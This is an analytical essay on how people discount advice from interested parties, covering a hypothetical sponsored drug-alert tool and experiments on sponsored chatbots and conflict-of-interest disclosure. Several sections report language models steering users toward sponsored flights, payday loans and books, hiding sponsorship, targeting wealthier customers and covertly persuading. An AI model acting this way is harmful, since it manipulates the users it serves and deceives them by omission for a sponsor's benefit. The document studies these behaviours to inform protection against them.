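People come fairly close to the standard when they are told the adviser's incentives. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 Americans judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit-card version, the adviser was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner who stood to gain a bonus of $0 to $1,000. Larger bonuses made people doubt the advice more, but less so when they thought the adviser cared about them. Average answers across the 16 combinations of relationship and incentive correlated with a Bayesian model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A simpler rule, goodwill minus incentive, fitted about as well.

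A follow-up with 555 people distinguished between the two explanations by giving adviser and listener a shared interest. In the medical version, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger payments now made people trust the advice more, as the Bayesian model predicted but the crude rule did not. So people don't treat every payment as a reason for doubt, and they shouldn't, because a vendor that earned more when patients did better would have a motive to give good advice.

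These were opinions about imagined human advisers, and every participant saw all the bonus sizes, which surely drew attention to them. Two studies offer some evidence from behaviour. In an experimental game by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options and was known to favour one. Players partly discounted recommendations for the favoured option, and more often chose neither. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, examined real trades on the New York Stock Exchange and found that large institutional investors allowed for the upward bias in analysts' recommendations. These investors are professionals with money at stake and time to study the analysts, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a doctor with four minutes left would do.

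### Advice against interest as a tactic

The drug example depends on the steered tool never advising against the drug. A vendor that understood the doctor's reasoning could have its tool occasionally advise against the drug to look honest.

Suppose the chance of steering is 50% and a steered tool advises against the drug for a fifth of patients, picked at random. When the tool advises against the drug, the chance that the drug was right for the patient is then 10.5%, instead of 4.5% with an honest tool, so the advice is still strong evidence against the drug. If the vendor instead picked patients for whom its own model had found the drug unsuitable, the chance would again be 4.5%, because the steered tool would be giving those patients honest advice.

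The larger danger is that the doctor will trust the tool too much with the next patient. If she takes one piece of advice against interest as proof of honesty, she will think the next recommendation has a 79% chance of being right. With random advice against the drug, the correct figure is 59%, because there is still a 23% chance that the tool is steered.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses advisers who build a reputation through accurate advice and eventually exploit it. A vendor could do this by giving excellent advice about cheap generic drugs and steering only the choice of an expensive one. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that such an adviser, with imperfect information, can deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because any bad advice might have been an honest mistake, and honest mistakes are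 common in drug choice. A doctor would do better to judge the alert's record on the sponsor's products separately from its record on everything else.

People may be poorly prepared for this tactic. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent research in which listeners reasoned about a speaker's motives but were not on guard against speakers who exploited that reasoning.

Suspicion can also distort honest advice. In Morris's model, an unbiased adviser who wants people to listen to her in future may advise against the suspect option even when she thinks it is right, so as not to look biased. Suppose an honest vendor were so worried about looking biased that its tool recommended the drug to only 60% of suitable patients instead of 90%. When the tool advised against the drug, there would then be a 16% chance that the drug was right for the patient. Morris finds that if the adviser cares enough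 about her reputation, her advice carries no information at all. Strong suspicion can therefore deprive people of good advice, even though it can also protect them from bad advice.

### A motive with no known direction

A doctor may know that someone paid the vendor without knowing who. Suppose the chance of steering is again 50%, but a steered tool is equally likely to recommend the drug for every patient or advise against it for every patient, perhaps for a rival's benefit. A recommendation then raises the chance that the drug is right to 50%, and advice against it lowers the chance to about 16%. When she knew that any steering favoured the drug, the figures were 43% and 4.5%. It is reasonable for her to be wary of all the tool's advice here, because she can't tell which advice serves the sponsor. If she learned who the sponsor was, she could again trust advice against its drug.

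This assumes that the vendor behaves the same way whether or not the doctor knows about the slant. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) lets advisers adapt, and finds many situations in which both sides do better if the bias stays hidden, partly because a strongly biased adviser can then communicate more precisely. But *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) finds that when a decision-maker doesn't know the direction of an expert's bias, some experts can lead them to exactly the choice the expert wants, even if every statement is verifiable.

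In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether people resist persuasion better when they know which position a chatbot will argue for. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about half. In the experiment with 1,216 people, some read a more specific warning that also named the position the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.5, which was not a significant difference.

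After a few exchanges, participants could probably tell which way the chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas a doctor has much less evidence to judge from when an alert names one drug. The warnings didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, so people seem to have been selective in what they discounted. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned people would also have resisted an honest one.

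### A biased tool that knows more than its user

Distrusting a biased tool can be a mistake if the user's own judgement is less accurate. Suppose a company sells a drug for tumours with a high share of cancer cells, and its software overestimates that share by 5 percentage points on average, with a random error of about 2 points. A pathologist working alone is unbiased, but her random error is about 10 points. Her average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is 10², or 100, while the software's is 5² + 2², or 29.

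She should therefore lean heavily on software that she knows to be biased. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, the weight of advice that minimises her squared error is:

> weight without correcting for the slant = 100 ÷ (100 + 29) = 0.78
>
> weight after subtracting 5 points = 100 ÷ (100 + 4) = 0.96

A vendor's motive hardly matters once the user can correct for its effect, but she can do that only if the slant is consistent and she knows its size. The steered drug tool gives the same output for every patient, so she can't recover the underlying model's assessment from it, however good that model is.

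Language models seem to slant their messages in a way that lets the receiver recover the truth, unless they are shown how to do otherwise. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, sent a message about it, and was rewarded for getting the receiver to pick a higher number. In theory, the models should send vague ranges, but they mostly stated the true number plus their slant. With the smallest slant, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. The pooled results leave out one model that often broke the required format. In those results, the messages carried 82% to 96% of the available information, depending on the slant, compared with 18% to 53% in the theory's most informative outcome. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

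The receiver was a statistical program that could learn each model's slant, which few doctors can do. The reasoning models could also be strategic when prompted. When the prompt specified how many ranges the theory called for, they stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. A vendor could therefore probably make a model's advice vaguer through prompting.

### Advice that the user can check

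The vendor's motive matters less when a recommendation is easy to check. Suppose a quick guideline check clears 95% of the patients whom the drug suits and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. A doctor sees an even chance that the tool was steered, and after its recommendation she puts the probability that the drug suits her patient at 43%. If the patient passes the check, that probability rises to 78%. If she were certain the tool was steered, she would still reach 67%, based only on her starting estimate and the guideline. If the check were perfect, the motive would not affect her belief about this drug, though the alert would still have influenced which drug she checked.

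Checking claims protects a doctor less well against omissions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Crawford and Sobel's setting from one in which information is verifiable and the adviser can withhold it but can't lie. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A doctor who checked the claim would find it accurate.

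She can still learn something from what the vendor chose to show her. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game in which 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them, and everyone knew which verdict would earn the contestant a reward. If a contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, the stick mildly supports that verdict. But if it was the longest stick available, the average is probably below five.

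Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to reveal their strongest evidence first. When these participants saw weak evidence, their belief moved away from the contestant's side, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest didn't have this expectation and stayed at 50. If a sponsored alert supports its brand with one small trial, a doctor can reason as the first group did, as long as the vendor would have known of any better trial and had room to cite it.

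## Sponsored recommendations from chat assistants

A doctor's suspicion of a sponsored alert is useful only if the sponsor's money changes the software's recommendations, and she will be suspicious only if she knows or guesses that the alert is sponsored. Researchers have studied both conditions in chat assistants, mostly ones recommending flights and e-books rather than drugs.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By October 2026, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

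Most of the experiments put the commercial aim inside the assistant's answer. Major chat services, by contrast, keep a visible boundary between ads and answers, as Qiu and Mei (2026) point out in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. The experiments show what an assistant can do when its vendor wants it to sell something, but not how often vendors want that. The boundary may move. OpenAI is testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user talk to a business-sponsored agent after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

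### Two flights to Mumbai

A company that deploys a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for an imaginary flight-booking site. The prompts asked the assistant to help visitors and to favour three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial. The researchers worded the request to favour sponsors as a suggestion, so that a model could put the customer first without disobeying an order.

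A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight nearly twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of these ranges it costs more than twice as much.

They tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates for some of the newest were:

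| Model | Developer | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | Alibaba | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 28% |

Every model received the same kind of instruction, so the differences between them come from how their developers built and trained them. The same sponsorship deal can therefore affect customers a lot or a little depending on whose model the booking site has licensed, and customers may not know whose it is.

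The models also recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to rich customers than to poor ones. The rate was 64% for customers such as neurosurgeons and law-firm attorneys, and 49% for customers such as fast-food and warehouse workers. Letting a model reason before answering widened this gap, mainly because it then recommended the sponsored flight to rich customers more often.

The size of the booking site's commission mattered much less than the customer's wealth. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and varied both wealth and commission on one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most five percentage points, and not always upwards. So a larger commission doesn't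 seem to make a model recommend sponsored options more often by itself, but it could give the vendor a reason to write a more forceful prompt.

When Wu and colleagues added a line telling the assistant to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but they seldom stopped altogether. Even with that line, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

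### What the assistants left out

In a second test, the customer asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast always did, and GPT-5.1 did in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting.

Some customers might welcome hearing about another flight, so the way the assistant describes it matters. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so an honest assistant should describe the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice at most half the time, and less often than that because the sponsored flight cost more. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

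Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers, but they found more serious problems with omissions. Most of the newer models nearly always gave the price, but on average 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, so the customer didn't learn about the motive. The figure was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which was relatively good at resisting the sponsor but among the worst at disclosing the sponsorship. The system prompts neither required nor forbade disclosure, so the models may simply omit it by default.

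### Study aids and payday loans

A third system prompt told the assistant to promote its sponsors when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In one version, users asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. Every model solved the problem, which made the services unnecessary, but Grok 4.1 Fast still promoted one in 47% of replies, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, and GPT-5.1 in none.

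In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, often to people already in financial trouble. The users needed money for rent, car repairs, a laptop or a brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their savings. Wu and colleagues show results for ten models, nine of which recommended the lenders in at least 60% of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1%. An expensive loan might be defensible when someone needs insulin today, but it is hard to see how it would benefit someone who has just gambled away their savings.

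Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 of their replies, and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted replies by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which also catches replies that advise against borrowing. They estimate from a sample of 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small for such a precise estimate, because the true error could be nearly 10% even if all 30 replies were counted correctly. An error of that size would not change the overall result. A bigger weakness is that neither team reports how often the same models mention payday lenders without a sponsor.

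### A short request from the customer

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could influence the recommendations themselves, by repeating the flight experiment with one of four short requests added to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
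| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The customer's request for a comparison reduced sponsored recommendations more than anything the booking site did. For GPT-4o, the request reduced them to zero, while telling the assistant in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%.

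The request for a table also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule probably accounts for most of the improvement, although the paper's title credits the table. For the open-weight models, asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well. Doctors rarely have such a simple rule. A doctor could ask an assistant to compare every suitable anticoagulant by bleeding risk and kidney limits before naming one. This experiment doesn't show whether that would remove a sponsor's influence, and the assistant could slant the comparison.

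Maier and colleagues also did not test the requests on the payday-loan users. They argue that people in financial distress cannot compare offers, so the developer's safety training is their only protection. That is plausible, but asking the assistant to list alternatives to borrowing might help such users, if they thought to ask.

The exact percentages in these experiments are uncertain because another language model had to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three different models classify the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. An earlier attempt gave 4.7% because the classifying model reached its output limit before giving an answer. The effect of the comparison request is much more certain, because the request kept the rate below 2% whichever model classified the replies.

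### Choosing an e-book

The flight experiments had no human customers, so they can't show whether people would notice the steering or follow it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books and chose one, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be "sponsored".

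The researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books. In the search condition, people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the other four, they talked to an assistant that ran on one of five recent models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The assistant either placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or tried to persuade people to choose them. Some people with a persuasive assistant were also warned that it would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. For others, the researchers told the persuasive assistant to hide what it was doing.

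| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing search with chat did not by itself significantly change how often people picked one, but a chat assistant that tried to persuade them nearly tripled the rate compared with search. Telling the assistant to hide its aim roughly halved the gain over random choice, because it then promoted the books less forcefully.

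The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Together with the flight results, this suggests that models differ more in how readily they act on a vendor's hint than in how well they sell when the vendor tells them to.

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the assistants persuaded people. Under open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and nearly always included praise that the other books didn't get. But the features that best predicted a sponsored choice were caveats about the unsponsored books and flat descriptions of them. Outright false claims were rare. A reader who checked every fact about the sponsored book would usually have found nothing wrong, because much of the slant was in how the assistant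 described the alternatives. (The researchers didn't vary these tactics directly, so the link with people's choices is a correlation.)

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who had noticed nothing scored zero. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. Most participants failed to identify sponsored books because they hadn't noticed any bias, and those who had noticed it were usually right about which books were sponsored.

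The label and warning roughly doubled detection accuracy but lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a 12-point reduction to a slight increase, so the label may still have reduced sponsored choices. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled condition in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January, as parts of separate experiments, which makes the comparison slightly weaker.

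Surprisingly, accuracy reached only 35% when the sponsored books carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion they had been warned about didn't count as bias. In Orchinik and Rand's political experiments, by contrast, a warning about chatbots' motives roughly halved persuasion. People often have political opinions before they talk to a chatbot, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar books has little information beyond the assistant's descriptions.

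To find out how much people valued their choices, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Then the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose, named the sponsored books and let people reconsider. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points where the chat assistant had only placed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points in the search condition, where the drop was not significant.

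Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created real conviction. That conviction was modest, since most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The small change after the debriefing may also mean that the sponsored books were about as good as the others. The researchers picked them at random from books that matched the person's request, so being steered towards one did little harm.

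Earlier work had suggested that people miss advertising inside a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that either included product placements in its answers or had no ads. About half of those whose answers carried a "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. People rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly than answers with labelled ones, but called the practice manipulative once they learned of it. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

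Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied decisions with higher, though hypothetical, stakes in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants considered financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, compared with roughly a third of the time after talking to a neutral one. Most still called the manipulative assistants helpful. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but 13% to 29% of the people with manipulative financial assistants mentioned signs of one.

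### A motive that nobody perceives

A hidden motive can change what an assistant recommends without changing how carefully people treat the recommendation. In the earlier drug example, a doctor who mistook a fully steered tool for an honest one would raise her confidence in the drug from 30% to 79%, when it should have stayed at 30%. Her reasoning would be sound, but she would have no reason to suspect steering.

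This also limits how much judging motives well can help users. Suppose that knowing about a vendor's motive helps doctors as much as vendor label C did in the earlier hypothetical experiment, reducing the share of wrong outputs they follow from 80% to 30%. If only 22% of doctors notice the motive, as under open persuasion in the e-book study, the average across all doctors falls only to 69%. If 15% notice, as under concealed persuasion, it falls to 73%. Experiments that tell everyone about a motive therefore overstate how much perceived motives protect people in ordinary use, where they must first notice the motive themselves.

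Noticing a promotion does not always help people, either. More than half of the people whom Salvi and colleagues warned still chose a sponsored book. Some may have noticed the promotion and liked the book anyway, which is reasonable if the book is as good as the others. A warning is more valuable when it helps people identify a worse option, but none of the books in the e-book experiment were known to be worse.

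### From books and flights to prescriptions

Neither the flight experiments nor the e-book experiment measures how well people tell good recommendations from bad ones. The flight experiments include a clearly worse option but no human decisions, and the e-book experiment records people's choices without a clearly worse option. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients would get the wrong drug if a sponsor steered a doctor's AI assistant.

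Several features of the e-book task probably made participants easier to steer than doctors would be. A bad choice had little effect on them. The researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking the assistant's claims. Participants also had no training in the subject, whereas a doctor has guidelines, colleagues and her own experience with the drug. The dermatologists in Küper's study, for example, seldom abandoned a correct answer after receiving wrong advice.

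Other features, however, suggest that sponsorship could have a larger effect in practice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, but a real advertiser could target the users most likely to want its product. The task was also a single session of about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, while a doctor may use the same assistant for months and grow to trust it on questions where no sponsor is involved. And a traveller can see that one fare is twice the other, but a doctor can't see on the screen that one anticoagulant is slightly worse for her patient.

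*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such results carry over from one subject to another. In this study, Google DeepMind gave its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, a covert goal and had it talk to people about public policy, investments or food supplements. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and results in one subject poorly predicted results in another.

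The results do not show that medical advice is safe. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison, and the model's safeguards may have made its health conversations duller. The supplements were fictitious, participants could lose only a small bonus, and none of them was making a clinical decision for a patient.

A model's behaviour in one setting also poorly predicts its behaviour in another. In Maier's replication, GPT-4o promoted unnecessary study services in 4 of 100 replies and payday lending in 100 of 100. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive flight in little more than a third of Wu's trials but the payday lenders in well over half. A hospital would therefore learn little about how an assistant handles a sponsored drug from finding that it was fair about flights or homework.

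The e-book study may be most relevant when a doctor is choosing among drugs that all seem acceptable. A sponsor can profit if she picks its brand from several that the guideline allows, and she has little reason to resist a suggestion that looks as good as the others. Most patients would suffer little or no harm, but a few would do worse on that brand, and many more might pay extra for it.

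## Disclosures of interest and promises of good intent

People seldom notice when a sponsor has steered an assistant, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. Vendors already attach messages about trust to their products, and three kinds are easily confused: warnings that the AI can make mistakes, disclosures that someone gains from the advice, and promises that the vendor puts users' interests first.

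### What a reasonable user should do with each message

Suppose the anticoagulant alert includes one of three statements: "This tool can make mistakes", "The maker of this drug helped pay for this tool", or "We put patients first".

The line about mistakes gives the doctor a reason to expect errors in every direction, so she should put less weight on the alert whether it favours the drug or advises against it. But this holds only if she didn't already know that software makes mistakes, and nearly every doctor does. Because the line appears under every output, it also can't help her find the outputs that are wrong. A warning that the tool often overestimates doses for patients with poor kidney function would be much more useful.

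The line about funding should make her discount recommendations of the sponsor's drug but not advice against it, for the reasons worked out earlier.

A vendor's promise of good intent toward patients should have almost no effect on how much users rely on its tool, because a vendor that steers its recommendations has at least as much reason to print that promise as an honest vendor does.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

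People adjust modestly to general information about an adviser's quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser was neutral, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. If an error warning works like a description of a poor adviser, it might reduce the weight people give to advice by about five percentage points, whether the advice is good or bad.

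In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can even make people overconfident. In the experiment, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and people's ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly with its position.

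The design can't support the argument, however. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one, so the question evidently measured something other than the disclaimer's influence. Todkar bases the claim of overconfidence on written comments, without comparing trust with and without a disclaimer. One participant, for example, had more confidence in an AI that seemed aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible, but a few comments can't show how common it is. The participants also made no decisions, and the texts did not include known errors for them to catch.

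### Coins in a jar

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosed conflicts of interest, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers paid 147 students to act as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value of the coins.

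Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, the estimator could read about it in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
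|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators allowed for some of this increase, but the gap between suggestion and guess widened by less than $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Estimators' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell by 34 cents a round, which was just short of significance.

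Disclosure could still have done harm even though the average guess under it, $18.14, was almost exactly right, because individual guesses were widely scattered around that average. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion sometimes brought an estimate closer to the true value, and discounting the suggestion moved the estimate further away.

A second experiment fixed this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they earned more for accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 when the conflict was disclosed. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly after a disclosure, but they still earned less than estimators who knew nothing of the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits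 of Transparency*).

The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others feel less guilty about slanting their advice once they have warned the listener, an effect called moral licensing. In a follow-up experiment, people judged misleading advice to be less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

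The people who configure a program might feel less guilty once a line about funding appears on the screen. They might also make the recommendation more forceful in response to doctors' scepticism. None of these experiments involved a software vendor, so both possibilities are untested.

The listener's difficulty probably carries over to software, because a number on a screen can influence an estimate whoever put it there. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to sway them. Answers shifted towards the figure, and none of these notices made a significant difference. A doctor who knows that a sponsor prefers larger doses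 may therefore still choose a larger dose after seeing one on the screen.

### Following an adviser one trusts less

Disclosure can also make people follow advice more often while trusting it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in *The Burden of Disclosure* by pairing strangers in the street. In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two dice, and a chooser picked which one to roll for prizes. Die A's prizes were clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred them. Advisers with a conflict of interest could win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. Choosers could see the full list of prizes, so they needed no expertise from the adviser.

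The table shows how often choosers took the worse die when an adviser with a conflict recommended it.

| When the chooser decided | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 53% | 81% |
| In front of the adviser, with bigger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| In front of the adviser, in a later experiment | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, free to change their minds after the adviser left | 28% | 50% |
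| After the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |

In the first of these experiments, disclosure lowered choosers' trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale and raised their discomfort about refusing from 2.57 to 3.14. The percentages leave out advisers who recommended the better die, which slightly weakens the comparison between randomly assigned groups. But when all the advisers with a conflict in that experiment are included, the share of choosers who took the worse die still rose from 42% to 76% with disclosure.

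Once the adviser has said what she stands to gain, the choosers can't refuse without visibly denying it to her. Sah and colleagues compare them to people who give money to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) describe a second pressure, the fear that rejecting the advice will look like accusing the adviser of bias.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a test on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the ticket. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it.

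Much of this pressure depends on the adviser knowing that the listener is aware of the conflict of interest. In another version of the dice experiment, 92% of choosers took the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally, 72% when the researchers disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 47% when the adviser didn't know that the chooser had found out.

A doctor reading a funding notice on a plain alert is probably closest to the choosers in that last group, since she can dismiss the alert without disappointing anyone in the room. The 47% is still concerning, because those choosers knew the motive, could see the better prizes and had little reason to feel embarrassed. Social pressure seems more likely when a sales representative explains the funding, or when a doctor tells her patient that the clinic earns money from a tool's recommendations. A chatbot that talks like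 a person might have a similar effect, but these experiments involved only human advisers.

### Disclosure as a credential

Some people take a disclosed interest as a sign of expertise. Sah describes recorded consultations with more than 250 men with prostate cancer, in which some surgeons said that their profession biased them towards surgery. Of the men who heard this, 71% had surgery, compared with 26% of the others. The surgeons who disclosed this bias may have differed in other ways, but a randomised experiment with about 450 men watching an actor found a smaller effect in the same direction, 74% against 65%. The men trusted the surgeon's expertise more after the disclosure.

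By the same reasoning, a doctor might assume, sometimes correctly, that a vendor backed by a drug company has better data on the company's drug.

In a field trial at the Cleveland Clinic, about 1,900 patients received appointment letters, some of which disclosed that the patient's doctor had received $20,000 or more from industry. Afterwards, 57% of the patients sent the disclosure knew about the payments. Sah reports no significant change in their trust in the doctor or the hospital, or in how often they missed or cancelled appointments. The trial is unusual in studying real patients, but it didn't record whether they followed their doctors' advice. The result also may not apply to AI decision support, because a doctor can ignore an alert more easily than a patient can change doctors.

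In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) report six experiments on whether people want to keep an adviser who has given them high-quality advice. People penalised advisers for disclosing a conflict of interest, even though the conflict had not affected the advice. A hospital that reacted this way might drop a sponsored tool that was serving its patients well.

### When disclosure helps

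*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers avoid the conflict of interest, which was unavoidable in the coin and dice experiments. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. Advisers could choose between earning $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% of advisers chose the payment that rewarded a high estimate, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The share of estimates within 10 dots of the truth rose from 14% without disclosure to 35% with it. Most advisers who turned down that payment gave ethical reasons, and they earned less than those who accepted it.

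An earlier experiment in the same series shows how much the choice mattered. Its 97 advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, and their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 dots too high without it.

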